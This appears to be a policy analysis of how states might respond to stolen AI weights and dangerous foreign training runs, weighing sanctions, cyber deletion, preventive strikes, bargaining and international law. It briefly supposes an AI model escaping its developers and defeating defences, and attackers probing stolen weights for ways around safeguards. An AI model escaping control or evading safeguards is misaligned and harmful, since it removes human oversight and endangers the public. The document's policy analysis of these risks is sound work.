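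Criminal and civil courts can punish a thief and order a company to delete the copies it is known to have. Legal action mainly harms the defendants, who can contest the evidence, but it can take years. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres, in files he had copied in 2022 and 2023. Such cases may deter other employees, but they don't stop anyone from using a stolen model in the meantime, and they rarely reach foreign intelligence officers.

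Sanctions on a company with a stolen or distilled model can make the model less profitable by cutting the company off from banks, suppliers and foreign customers. They do little to stop a government from using the model in secret. They also hurt employees who had no part in the theft, and could create legal trouble for people elsewhere who rely on the company's other models.

Takedown requests, which ask websites to remove a public copy, mainly stop casual users from finding it. In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people kept sharing them. That July, Meta released an improved version, Llama 2, for the public to download. Even removing every leaked copy would have kept such a model from the public for less than five months. Takedowns do little harm when a file is plainly stolen,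 though a mistaken request can remove legitimate research.

Governments can defend the likely targets without finding the thief. If the stolen model is good at hacking, its developer can use its own copy to find and help fix flaws in widely used software. If the model could help someone make a pathogen, companies that sell DNA can screen orders more strictly. Some targets, such as small hospitals, will be slow to install the fixes. But these defences harm almost nobody, and they also protect against open models that reach the same level later. The last-resort criterion therefore favours trying them before any measure that damages computers abroad.

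Of these measures, only a state cyber operation to delete the copies could take the model away from an uncooperative thief. But it cannot delete copies on an unplugged drive, and it may destroy other people's data on a shared server, perhaps in a country that had nothing to do with the theft. The thief also learns that someone has access to the server, so intelligence agencies may lose the chance to watch how the thief uses the model. The case for deletion is strongest in the first hours after the theft, when the weights may still be on a single known machine.

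### What full recovery would be worth

Even if a government could delete every copy of a stolen model, the benefit would last only until the thief could download an equally good open-weight model. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. AISI put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested through most of 2025.

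Suppose someone steals a model a month after its release, the company takes a month to notice, and the government takes another month to find the copies. Deleting every copy then denies the thief the capability for one month if an open model of equal ability appears four months after the original's release, and for four months if it appears after seven.

The government may also miss a copy. If the thief has made three copies and the government has an independent 80% chance of deleting each, it has a 51% chance of deleting them all. The expected delay is p(L − t), where p is the chance of complete deletion, L is how many months open models lag, and t is the number of months from the model's release to the deletion, which is negative if the deletion comes first.

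| When the theft happens | Lag of open models (L) | Time of deletion (t) | Delay if every copy goes | Expected delay at 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month after release | 4 months | 3 months after release | 1 month | About 2 weeks |
| One month after release | 7 months | 3 months after release | 4 months | About 2 months |
| Six months before release | 4 months | 4 months before release | 8 months | About 4 months |

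A two-week delay would rarely justify an operation that might damage bystanders' computers or provoke a nuclear-armed state. But recovery is worth much more if the thief took a model the company was still keeping secret, as the last row shows. The published lags are measured from one release to the next, so they leave out the months a model spends inside the company before release.

The lag could also be much longer for an exceptional model. AISI says the gains in cyber capability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 were among the largest it has seen, and warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will match them. Kimi K3's weak results suggest this warning was justified. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months, compared with the four months it had found for general capability.

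These averages may also be a poor guide to any particular danger. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, objects that Epoch's index tests models in simple, standard setups rather than in the software people use with them. AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. An open model could match a stolen one at programming and still be much worse at helping someone design a virus.

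Even a short delay can matter a lot if the harm would come quickly. One month may be enough for defenders to finish repairing critical software, or for a terrorist group to get the help it needs with a weapon. Stolen weights also give attackers an advantage that an equally capable open model does not. Attackers can search a private copy for ways around the original's safeguards without the company noticing, then use what they find against the version that serves its customers.

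How far open models lag depends partly on copying. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of the Chinese developers it accused of distillation depends in significant part on what they extracted from American models. If that is right, blocking distillation would put open models further behind, which would make it more valuable to keep a stolen model out of use.

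## Weighing the costs of acting against the alternatives

A government may have strong evidence that a training run is dangerous and a good chance of delaying it, and still do more harm than good by acting. An attack could start a war, and if the run was harmless, people would lose the model's benefits. Proportionality requires the government to weigh these harms against the harm it expects to prevent. Last resort requires it to consider whether another measure would work better.

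### A decision rule

Let p be the probability that the run leads to a catastrophe if nobody interferes, and L the loss from that catastrophe. Acting removes a share r of the risk. It has a direct cost C, which includes deaths and damage at the site, and a probability q of escalating into a war that would cause a loss W. If the run was harmless, stopping it also forgoes a benefit B. Acting beats doing nothing if

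prL > C + qW + (1 − p)B

The left side is the expected loss that acting prevents, and the right side is the expected cost of acting. Solving for p gives the lowest probability of catastrophe at which acting is worthwhile:

p* = (C + qW + B) / (rL + B)

Suppose the catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and a war 60. The attack does 2 units of direct harm, a harmless run would bring 5 units of benefit, and the attack removes 30% of the risk but has a 20% chance of starting the war. The top of the fraction is 2 + 12 + 5 = 19 and the bottom is 30 + 5 = 35, so the threshold is about 54%. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% should leave the run alone, even though the war is unlikely and would be less harmful than the catastrophe.

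The units are arbitrary and the numbers only illustrate the method. Changing only r and q moves the threshold a long way.

| Share of risk removed (r) | Chance of war (q) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 54% |
| 30% | 2% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 20% | None: acting is never worthwhile |

In the last row, acting costs 14 and prevents a loss of at most 10, even if catastrophe is certain. With these costs, a government that could remove less than 14% of the risk would have no case for attacking, however sure it was of the danger. This matters because most attacks on a large country's AI projects would only delay them, and a delay removes risk only if people use the time well. An attack could even increase the risk, making r negative, if the developer resumed the run at a secret site with fewer safety checks, for instance.

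The probability in the rule, p, is also lower than the probability analysts estimate when they study a suspicious site, because a forbidden run may be harmless. Two independent signs made it 62% likely that the hidden cluster hosted a forbidden run. If one in ten such runs would lead to catastrophe, p is about 6%, which is below every threshold in the table.

### The least certain inputs

Governments can estimate the direct cost of an operation fairly well. They know much less about the benefit forgone (B), but the threshold is not very sensitive to it. Doubling B in the first example raises the threshold only from 54% to 60%. Halving the chance of war instead lowers it to 37%, and doubling the share of risk removed lowers it to 29%.

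Nobody has good data on q or r. No state has bombed a data centre on the territory of a nuclear power to stop a training run, so any figure for q comes from analogies with other crises. r depends on how long the delay lasts and how everyone uses it. Advisers who agree about the danger could therefore disagree about whether to act.

Doing nothing also carries some risk of war. A state that gained a decisive advantage might attack its neighbours, or a third country might strike the run on its own. The relevant q is therefore how much an attack raises the chance of war. If the chance is 20% with an attack and 5% without one, q is 15% and the threshold falls from 54% to 46%.

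Delaying a training run may be dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that war is most likely in a long, ambiguous period before human-level AI arrives, when states have to guess at one another's capabilities. A faster and more transparent race might be safer. If she is right, a government that sabotages a run prolongs the period in which a miscalculation is most likely. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that the speed of the race is the problem, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. On his view, a delay could help, but only if it slows the race. A developer trying to make up lost time after an attack might well cut more corners.

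The threshold also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a state counts the full loss from being dominated by a rival but ignores two-thirds of the harm from a war because it would fall on other countries. It would use 20 for W instead of 60 and get a threshold of 31% instead of 54%. This would violate proportionality, which requires counting the harm to everyone, including people in the country under attack.

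### Small chances of enormous losses

The decision rule seems to support people who would use force to prevent even a tiny chance of human extinction. In the first example, raising L alone from 100 to 10,000 lowers the threshold from 54% to 0.6%.

Cheney's "one per cent doctrine" of treating a 1% chance as a certainty is a cruder version of this argument. With the original numbers and a 1% chance of catastrophe, the attack prevents an expected loss of 0.3 but causes one of almost 19. A government that treated the 1% as a certainty would calculate that the attack prevents a loss of 30 and causes one of 14, so it would attack. The doctrine goes well beyond giving large losses their proper weight, because it overstates the benefit a hundredfold while leaving the chance of war unchanged.

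In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more careful case for guarding against worst-case scenarios. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians tend to delay precautions that they must pay for now but that bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, a situation Sunstein distinguishes from ordinary risk. All three points apply to AI and are good reasons not to dismiss a danger because it is unfamiliar.

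They give much less support to an attack on a nuclear-armed state. Sunstein's main example is climate change, where the usual precautions are expensive but could hardly cause a catastrophe of comparable size. In his later book *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he objects that a rule against every course of action with a 1% chance of significant harm would lead to paralysis and might forbid even doing nothing. An attack with a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war would break such a rule.

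War between nuclear powers could be the same kind of catastrophe the attacker fears. If L is 10,000 because it includes the loss of all future generations, W has to include that loss too, multiplied by the chance that a nuclear war would end civilisation for good. When the stakes are this large, C and B hardly matter, and the threshold is roughly (q/r) × (W/L). If the war would still be 60% as bad as the AI catastrophe, raising the stakes on both sides lowers the threshold only from 54% to about 40%.

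Someone might reply that extinction is far worse than a war with survivors. Suppose we ignore every harm from the war except a 5% chance that humanity never recovers. W is then 500 and the threshold is 3.6%, so the extreme-stakes argument still has some force. But other small chances now matter too. If there is a 1% chance that the model would prevent extinction from some unrelated cause, B rises by about 100 and the threshold rises to about 6.7%. Nobody can estimate these chances well enough to distinguish 1% from 0.1%, and a tenfold change in any of them can reverse the decision.

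A government that adopts a low threshold will probably act on it more than once. If it attacks ten projects and each attack has an independent 20% chance of starting a war, the chance of at least one war is 89%. At 2% per attack, the chance is still 18%. Rival governments could adopt the same threshold, and each could probably find a foreign project that exceeded it.

*Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (Posner and Sykes, 2005) tries to justify early force more formally. It models a state's decision to use force against a "rogue" state and argues that, under certain conditions, self-defence may properly extend to threats that are not yet imminent. The argument is most plausible when the target is much weaker than the attacker, so a low q may be reasonable if the hidden cluster is in such a state. But the rival in the first test case has nuclear weapons, and the argument may fail completely there.

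Extreme stakes support low-harm measures much better than drastic ones. Suppose that asking for an inspection does 0.1 units of harm, carries no risk of war, lets the run continue and removes 5% of the risk. With the original L of 100, the threshold probability is 2%. A government can therefore respond to small probabilities without using force.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein recommends that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm spend resources now on an "option" to prevent it later. For a training run, the option might be an agreement to test the partly trained model, or a way to pause the run, accepted by the developer in advance.

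For example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% and an inspection next month will settle whether the run is dangerous. Attacking now has an expected value of −1.5 with the numbers in the first example. If the government waits, an attack will remove only 20% of the risk instead of 30%, but the government will attack only if the danger is real, so waiting has an expected value of 3. Waiting is not always better. If the chance of catastrophe were 70%, the expected value would be 5.5 for attacking now and 4.2 for waiting. Real inspections would also leave some doubt, which would make waiting less valuable than in this example.

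### Why states may attack anyway

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to find it. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength later.

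Suppose two states share territory worth 100 a year and look two years ahead. If they fight now, the established state has a 70% chance of winning all the territory for both years, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting is therefore worth 130 to the established state (70% of 200, less 10). If it waits, its rival will acquire new weapons, and the established state's chance of winning a war in the second year will fall to 20%. The rival will then have to offer it only 10 (20% of 100, less 10) to keep the peace. Even if the rival gives up all the territory in the first year, the established state gets only 110 by waiting, so it attacks.

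Both states would have done better if the rival could have guaranteed the established state 35 in the second year. The established state would have received 135 instead of 130, and the rival 65 instead of 50. But once the rival was stronger, it would have had an incentive to break the promise.

If the rival's new weapons lowered the established state's chance of winning only to 50%, waiting would be worth up to 140 and the two could make a deal. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) showed more generally that bargaining can collapse, even when each state knows everything about the other, if power shifts so far and so fast that no concession now can make up for it. A rival about to gain a decisive strategic advantage would be an extreme case, because the other state could expect almost nothing afterwards.

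The commitment problem explains why the established state would attack, but it doesn't justify the attack. In this example, the rival would gain whatever the established state lost in the second year, while the war destroys 20 that neither gets back, so the attack leaves the two states worse off in total. To justify it, the established state would have to show that the rival would use its power to do serious harm, not merely to get a larger share.

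Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), think that commitment problems explain less than this. States usually choose whether to make the military investments that shift power. If others can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it, and there is peace. War becomes a risk when a state might invest in secret, because it may hope to present others with a finished weapon, and they may attack on suspicion. Their example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

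They also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against targets that are not arming. The decision rule leads to a similar result because a larger r lowers the threshold, so the government needs less evidence to attack and will attack more innocent targets. A better way of disabling hidden clusters could therefore lead to more mistaken attacks unless governments also got better at identifying the clusters.

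Better bargaining would not completely remove the danger. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, find that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the two sides have different information about the balance of power. A state may also rationally accept some risk of war to create a fait accompli. Secret training runs could produce both problems, since the developer knows more than its rivals and might hope to finish before they can object.

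Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash applied this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the RAND report that followed examine three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, quotes the report's four variables:

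1. The expected shift in the balance of power, such as its size and speed.
2. The effectiveness of the available preventive measures.
3. The costs of those measures.
4. How inevitable leaders think a conflict with the rival is, counting excessive demands that the rival might make once it is stronger.

A measure's effectiveness corresponds to r in the decision rule, and its costs correspond to C and qW. The expected shift and the inevitability of conflict affect p and L as leaders perceive them. According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first country. Clark infers that slow adoption would reduce the danger because countries that were behind would feel they had time to catch up.

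Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. This is a judgement about politics, and they give no percentage. *Demonstrating Restraint* places their work at the low end of a very wide range of estimates and that of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. A low probability that states will attack is also compatible with a high q, since leaders may hold back because they think an attack would probably lead to war.

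More surprisingly, they find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This is probably because a state with AGI already knows what the technology can do and may have new ways of attacking at low risk. A state that is behind has to act on a forecast, against an opponent that may soon be much stronger.

If this is right, the most likely preventive attack would also be among the hardest to justify. A state that attacks to keep a monopoly is protecting the kind of advantage that others have reason to fear. Even if it sincerely believes that the second developer is careless and will lose control, it would need evidence of that carelessness, and it would have to explain why it could not reduce the danger with less harm by sharing its safety methods.

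### Last resort as a comparison

A strike that beats doing nothing may still be a bad choice, because governments almost always have other options. Suppose that a mixture of talks, inspections and defensive preparations costs 3, carries no added risk of war, forgoes a benefit of only 1 if the run was harmless, and removes 20% of the risk. That could mean a 40% chance of cutting the risk in half. Compared with doing nothing, this alternative and the strike in the first example have these expected values:

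| Probability of catastrophe | Strike | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −12 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 2 | 8.6 |
| 100% | 16 | 17 |

The strike is better than doing nothing if the probability of catastrophe is above 54%, but it is never better than the alternative, even if catastrophe is certain. It removes only another 10% of the risk, which is not worth a 20% chance of war. Showing that the strike is better than doing nothing therefore does not show that it is a last resort. But if the strike would remove 90% of the risk, it would be better than the alternative whenever the probability of catastrophe was above about 20%.

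Last resort requires a government to have good reason to think that other measures would not work well enough, but it does not have to try them all first. A year of talks, for example, would be too slow to stop a training run that will end in two weeks. But negotiating first has an advantage, because the government can usually still attack later, though the target may use the time to disperse its chips. Attacking first will probably make negotiation much harder.

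For action between states, the most developed alternatives are demonstrated restraint, resilience and negotiated limits.

### Demonstrated restraint

A state that is ahead in AI can promise not to use its lead to threaten other states' survival. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, describes two ways the United States could make such a promise believable. The government can ensure that breaking its word would harm it, for example by making the promise publicly so that its reputation would suffer. It can also make aggression very difficult or impossible for itself, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. They discuss measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow and changing the government's internal procedures for using AI.

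The commitment problem remains. A promise reassures others only if an aggressive government would lose more than it could gain by breaking it. The gains from a decisive advantage could be so large that an aggressive government would behave well until it had one. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, at least if the country seemed to benefit. Even a sincere government may change its mind or lose an election before the promise matters.

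The promise has to cover private companies too. Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power, although DeepMind was part of a company. If rivals don't distinguish a company's model from the government's, the government cannot reassure them by limiting only its own projects.

American promises of restraint do not have to be perfectly credible, however. Suppose a rival is considering covert sabotage that it thinks has a 2% chance of leading to war. In the earlier example, this sabotage would be justified if the rival put the chance of disaster at 23% or more. The rival thinks there is a 60% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 70% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 60% chance that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. Multiplied together, these give about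 a 25% chance of disaster, which is just enough to justify sabotage. If American promises lower the last figure to 40%, the total falls to about 17%, below the threshold. The promises also need to hold only until the rival catches up or finds some other protection.

The main limitation of restraint is that it addresses only the fear of domination. A government that has sincerely promised never to threaten anyone can still lose control of its model. A state that wants to stop a rival's run also cannot exercise restraint on the rival's behalf, though it can ask for assurances and offer its own. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and he centres his strategy on resilience.

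### Resilience

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand dangerous developments in AI, whatever course the race takes, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

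A government can start on most of this alone, without knowing what a rival's run will produce. Mazarr would add stronger protection for critical infrastructure, better cybersecurity, and practice operating when important systems fail. He compares the goal to the source of nuclear stability in the Cold War, when each side knew the other could retaliate after any first strike. A state confident of surviving and retaliating has less to fear from a rival's new model, so p and L both fall.

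Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will develop through many small steps and arrive unevenly across fields, which would give defenders time to adapt. If a model improved very suddenly, or escaped its developers and tried to defeat the defences, resilience might give them little time. Resilience also takes years to build, so it is hardly an alternative for a government that first notices the danger halfway through a training run.

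Dispersing and reinforcing data centres makes AI projects more resilient to attack, which should discourage preventive strikes and, by the reasoning of Debs and Monteiro, reduce mistaken ones. But the same measures would also protect a training run that outsiders had good reason to stop, and they can make inspections harder, particularly if the state hides some of its sites. A government could limit the difficulty for inspectors by telling them where its dispersed data centres are.

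### Negotiated limits

If both states slow down together, neither has to bomb the other to avoid falling behind. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model when such an arrangement could last. In their model, two countries each choose between developing AGI carefully and developing it faster with less attention to safety. Exactly one country reaches AGI first, and the other benefits somewhat from adopting the technology later.

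To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose the first country to build AGI gains 10 and the other gains 2. The two are equally likely to be first if they move at the same pace, but a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance. If the winner accelerated, its AGI also damages both countries.

| Choices | Payoffs if the damage to each is 2 | Payoffs if the damage to each is 5 |
|---|---|---|
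| Both careful | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 6.8 for it, 2 for the other | 4.4 for it, −0.4 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 4 each | 1 each |

When the damage is 2, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 when they could have had 6. When the damage is 5, neither has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping. But a country that expects the other to accelerate will still accelerate too, because it gets 1 by doing so and −0.4 by holding back. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived dangers exceed the advantage of being first, though a race remains possible.

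The model assumes that both countries have the same beliefs about the danger. If instead one thinks the damage is 5 and the other thinks it is 2, the more optimistic country will accelerate and the agreement will fail. Evidence of danger that both sides trust could therefore help sustain an agreement as much as penalties for breaking it.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Philip Root (2026) also gives the United States and China the option of sabotaging each other. In his simplest model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes accumulating dangers to both countries, such as misuse and AI systems with the wrong goals. These results depend on the payoffs he assumes,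 so they do not show what the two governments would do. Still, both models suggest that agreement is easier when the two sides share a fear of losing control of AI than when each mainly fears the other.

The most serious practical weakness is the difficulty of checking compliance. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that arms control suits AI badly because AI's civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often identical. Inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that makes military systems recognisable, for instance by using distinct hardware. This might reduce the fear of a surprise military advantage, but it would do little about a civilian model that escapes control, because that danger does not depend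 on the model's intended use.

When the danger is loss of control, an agreed limit on the training run is the most direct alternative to force, because a promise of good intentions does not make the model safer and defences against it might fail. A state that claims to have no alternative to force should therefore have offered a limit that the rival could reasonably accept, such as a pause on both sides with mutual inspection. If it demanded that only the rival stop training, a refusal would not show that agreement was impossible.

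## What international law allows

International law does not normally let states stop a rival's training run by force, even if the rival has rejected a reasonable offer of mutual limits. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another's "territorial integrity or political independence". The ban also covers threats, so a government may break it by publicly threatening to bomb a rival's data centres.

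The Charter has two exceptions to its ban on the use of force. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", for the victim and for states that help it. Articles 39 and 42 let the Security Council authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Council. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses that the state also bears the burden of justifying it.

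Training a model is not an armed attack. The developer is running calculations on its own chips and has not yet done anything to anyone abroad. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state does not carry out an armed attack on a government merely by arming the rebels fighting it. Building a new capability is even further from an attack. According to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026), the Court also declined, in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, to treat merely possessing them as an unlawful threat.

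Loss of control fits Article 51 even less well. Most frontier developers are private companies, and a state is generally responsible for a company's conduct only if it directs or controls that conduct. If a model escaped without anyone ordering it to, that would be an accident, even if it killed many people. If a government used a finished model to destroy another country's power stations, the victim could defend itself. Many governments would also accept self-defense against an imminent attack of that kind, but an ordinary training run does not meet even the looser tests of imminence.

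### What the Security Council could do

The Security Council can act on a "threat to the peace" before any attack, and it has interpreted that term broadly. In 2014 it applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which nobody had caused deliberately, so it could also apply it to an AI system that its developers may be unable to control. The Council could then order a pause, impose sanctions under Article 41 or, if sanctions would be inadequate, authorise force.

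The Security Council can also impose a duty that no treaty contains. In 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not forbid in itself. It could likewise order a state to suspend a training run.

Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A member involved in a dispute must abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so China and the United States can each veto any measure against their own training runs. The Council is more likely to act against the hidden cluster if no permanent member wants to protect the state that hosts it.

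### Osirak and the 2002 doctrine

The UN Security Council's clearest statement on preventive strikes came after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. *Resolution 487* (1981), which all fifteen members supported, condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It noted that Iraq had joined the NPT, which Israel had not, and had accepted inspections that inspectors said were working. It affirmed every state's right to develop technology for peaceful purposes and said that Iraq had a right to redress. It also described the attack as a threat to the whole inspection system, since a state gains little from opening its reactors to inspectors if a neighbour may still bomb them.

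The United States gave two different reasons for voting in favour. One, quoted by Just Security, was that another state's capacity to injure or destroy is not "a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, told the Council that her government's judgement rested solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. Her reason could allow a strike after talks have failed. The first reason would rule out a strike even then, and it applies well to AI because a powerful model is at most a capacity to do harm.

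In its *National Security Strategy* of September 2002, the Bush administration tried to widen the right of self-defence. It wanted to adapt the idea of an imminent threat to cover terrorists and hostile states seeking weapons of mass destruction, and to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". Someone who wants to stop a training run could use the same argument, because it lets a large danger make up for missing evidence of an attack.

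Most governments did not accept this doctrine. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, warned in 2003 that it could lead to more unilateral and lawless uses of force. The UN high-level panel whose criteria appear in the first section responded in 2004 that a state with good arguments and good evidence for preventive action should take them to the Security Council. If the Council refused, the panel said, there would "by definition" be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment. At a 2005 summit, governments agreed that the Charter was sufficient to deal with the full range of threats. Even the United States relied mainly on older Council resolutions, rather than its new doctrine, when it gave the Council its legal case for invading Iraq.

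The panel's answer may be too optimistic for AI, because a nearly finished training run leaves little time for persuasion and an escaped model may be impossible to contain. That is a reason to change the law, but governments have not done so.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025 and told the UN Security Council that this was the last window of opportunity to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States joined the attack on 22 June and said it was defending Israel. *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith, 2025) explains that the American legal case therefore depended on Israel's. At the Council's emergency meeting on 22 June, only Israel clearly supported the American strike.

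Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, set out a defence of the Israeli attack in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). The last-window test requires a committed attacker and a last chance to act, and Schmitt added that the attacker must have the capability to attack. Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and Schmitt thought they should bear the risk that others would believe them. Iran had no nuclear weapon, and American intelligence had said in March that it was not building one. Schmitt answered that the likelihood that Iran would soon acquire one might be enough, because it could assemble a bomb in secret and store it underground.

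It was harder to show that this was the last chance to act, because Iran and the United States had another round of talks scheduled for 15 June. Schmitt concluded that lawyers could reasonably argue either way. But Terry Gill, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), saw no open sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack and thought the strikes had much more in common with preventive war than with self-defence.

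Gill also found that states had not acquired a new right of "forcible counterproliferation", meaning a right to destroy weapons programmes in hostile hands. Few governments protested when Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007, but silence does not create a new rule, and an exception to a rule as basic as the ban on using force would need the support of nearly every state.

Some lawyers avoid the problem of imminence by arguing that Israel and Iran were already at war. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025), agree that preventive self-defence is unlawful, but they think the two countries had been in conflict since October 2023, through armed groups that Iran supported and through direct strikes in 2024. On this view, Israel escalated an existing conflict and did not need a new armed attack to justify the escalation, which still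 had to be necessary and proportionate.

The United States adopted a stronger version of this argument after it and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) described the operation as the latest stage of an ongoing conflict and claimed that peaceful measures had failed. In an April memorandum, the State Department's legal adviser added that a state need not keep reassessing necessity and proportionality during such a conflict. Just Security's critique points out that President Trump had announced the "Official END" of the 2025 war, and that the legal adviser identified no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States since then. Before the attack, Omani mediators had also expected talks to continue the following week.

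The legal case for attacking the rival's run would be much weaker than the case for these disputed strikes. Everyone who defended the strikes relied on Iran's threats and on a history of violence between the parties. A state that merely announces a large training run has not threatened to destroy anyone, and two nuclear powers that compete over AI are not already at war.

### No treaty limits training runs

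On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had also broken its commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by failing to cooperate with inspectors. That did not make the attack lawful, because under the agency's rules such cases go to the Security Council. But other governments could cite the breach when they demanded inspections or imposed sanctions.

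No general treaty forbids a training run of any size. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice said that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted. By the same reasoning, an unwritten rule seems unlikely to limit a state's chips. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its members to consider banning some uses of AI, but it sets no limit on training and lets them exempt national security. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid a run meant to help design biological weapons, because it bans developing them by any method. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would bind only the states that joined it.

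*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. It bases this duty on the precautionary principle and the human right to life. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. The principle comes from environmental law, but states have also applied it to public health. The right to life obliges governments to protect people from foreseeable dangers, including those created by private companies. Since many experts warn of extinction, the paper concludes that states must assess and regulate dangerous AI development now.

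The argument has some support in human rights decisions. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the UN Human Rights Committee considered a threat to life from rising seas that was ten to fifteen years away. It found violations of other rights but not of the right to life. China has signed but not ratified the treaty that the Committee oversees. The status of the precautionary principle outside environmental law is also uncertain, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice refused to use it to shift the burden of proof. A government therefore cannot treat the duty as settled law, although a court could accept it.

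Even if the duty exists, a breach would not allow other states to use force, because it creates no exception to Article 2(4). The duty requires reasonable supervision rather than a guarantee of safety, so a state that licensed and monitored a dangerous run might have complied. If a state did nothing, others could demand that it start regulating, take it to court if one had jurisdiction, or possibly use countermeasures. The duty would also bind the accusing state, which would be in a poor position to enforce it abroad if it left its own AI companies unregulated.

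### Cyber operations and other measures below force

Export controls are usually lawful. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that a state does not have to keep trading with another unless it has promised to in a treaty. Interdiction is harder to justify. A warship normally needs the flag state's consent to stop a foreign merchant ship on the high seas, and the UN General Assembly's definition of aggression includes blockading another state's ports.

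Cyber sabotage can be a use of force if its effects resemble those of a conventional attack. This is the test in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which is influential but does not bind states. The manual's first edition treats Stuxnet as a use of force because of the physical damage it did, but reports disagreement about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack. By this test, sabotage that destroyed thousands of chips would probably violate Article 2(4), while sabotage that only interrupted their calculations probably would not.

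An interruption might still violate the other state's sovereignty. Governments disagree about when this happens:

- France regards a cyberattack on its systems as a breach of sovereignty, and the African Union took a similarly strict position in 2024.
- Germany accepts that there is a rule of sovereignty, but excludes operations with negligible effects.
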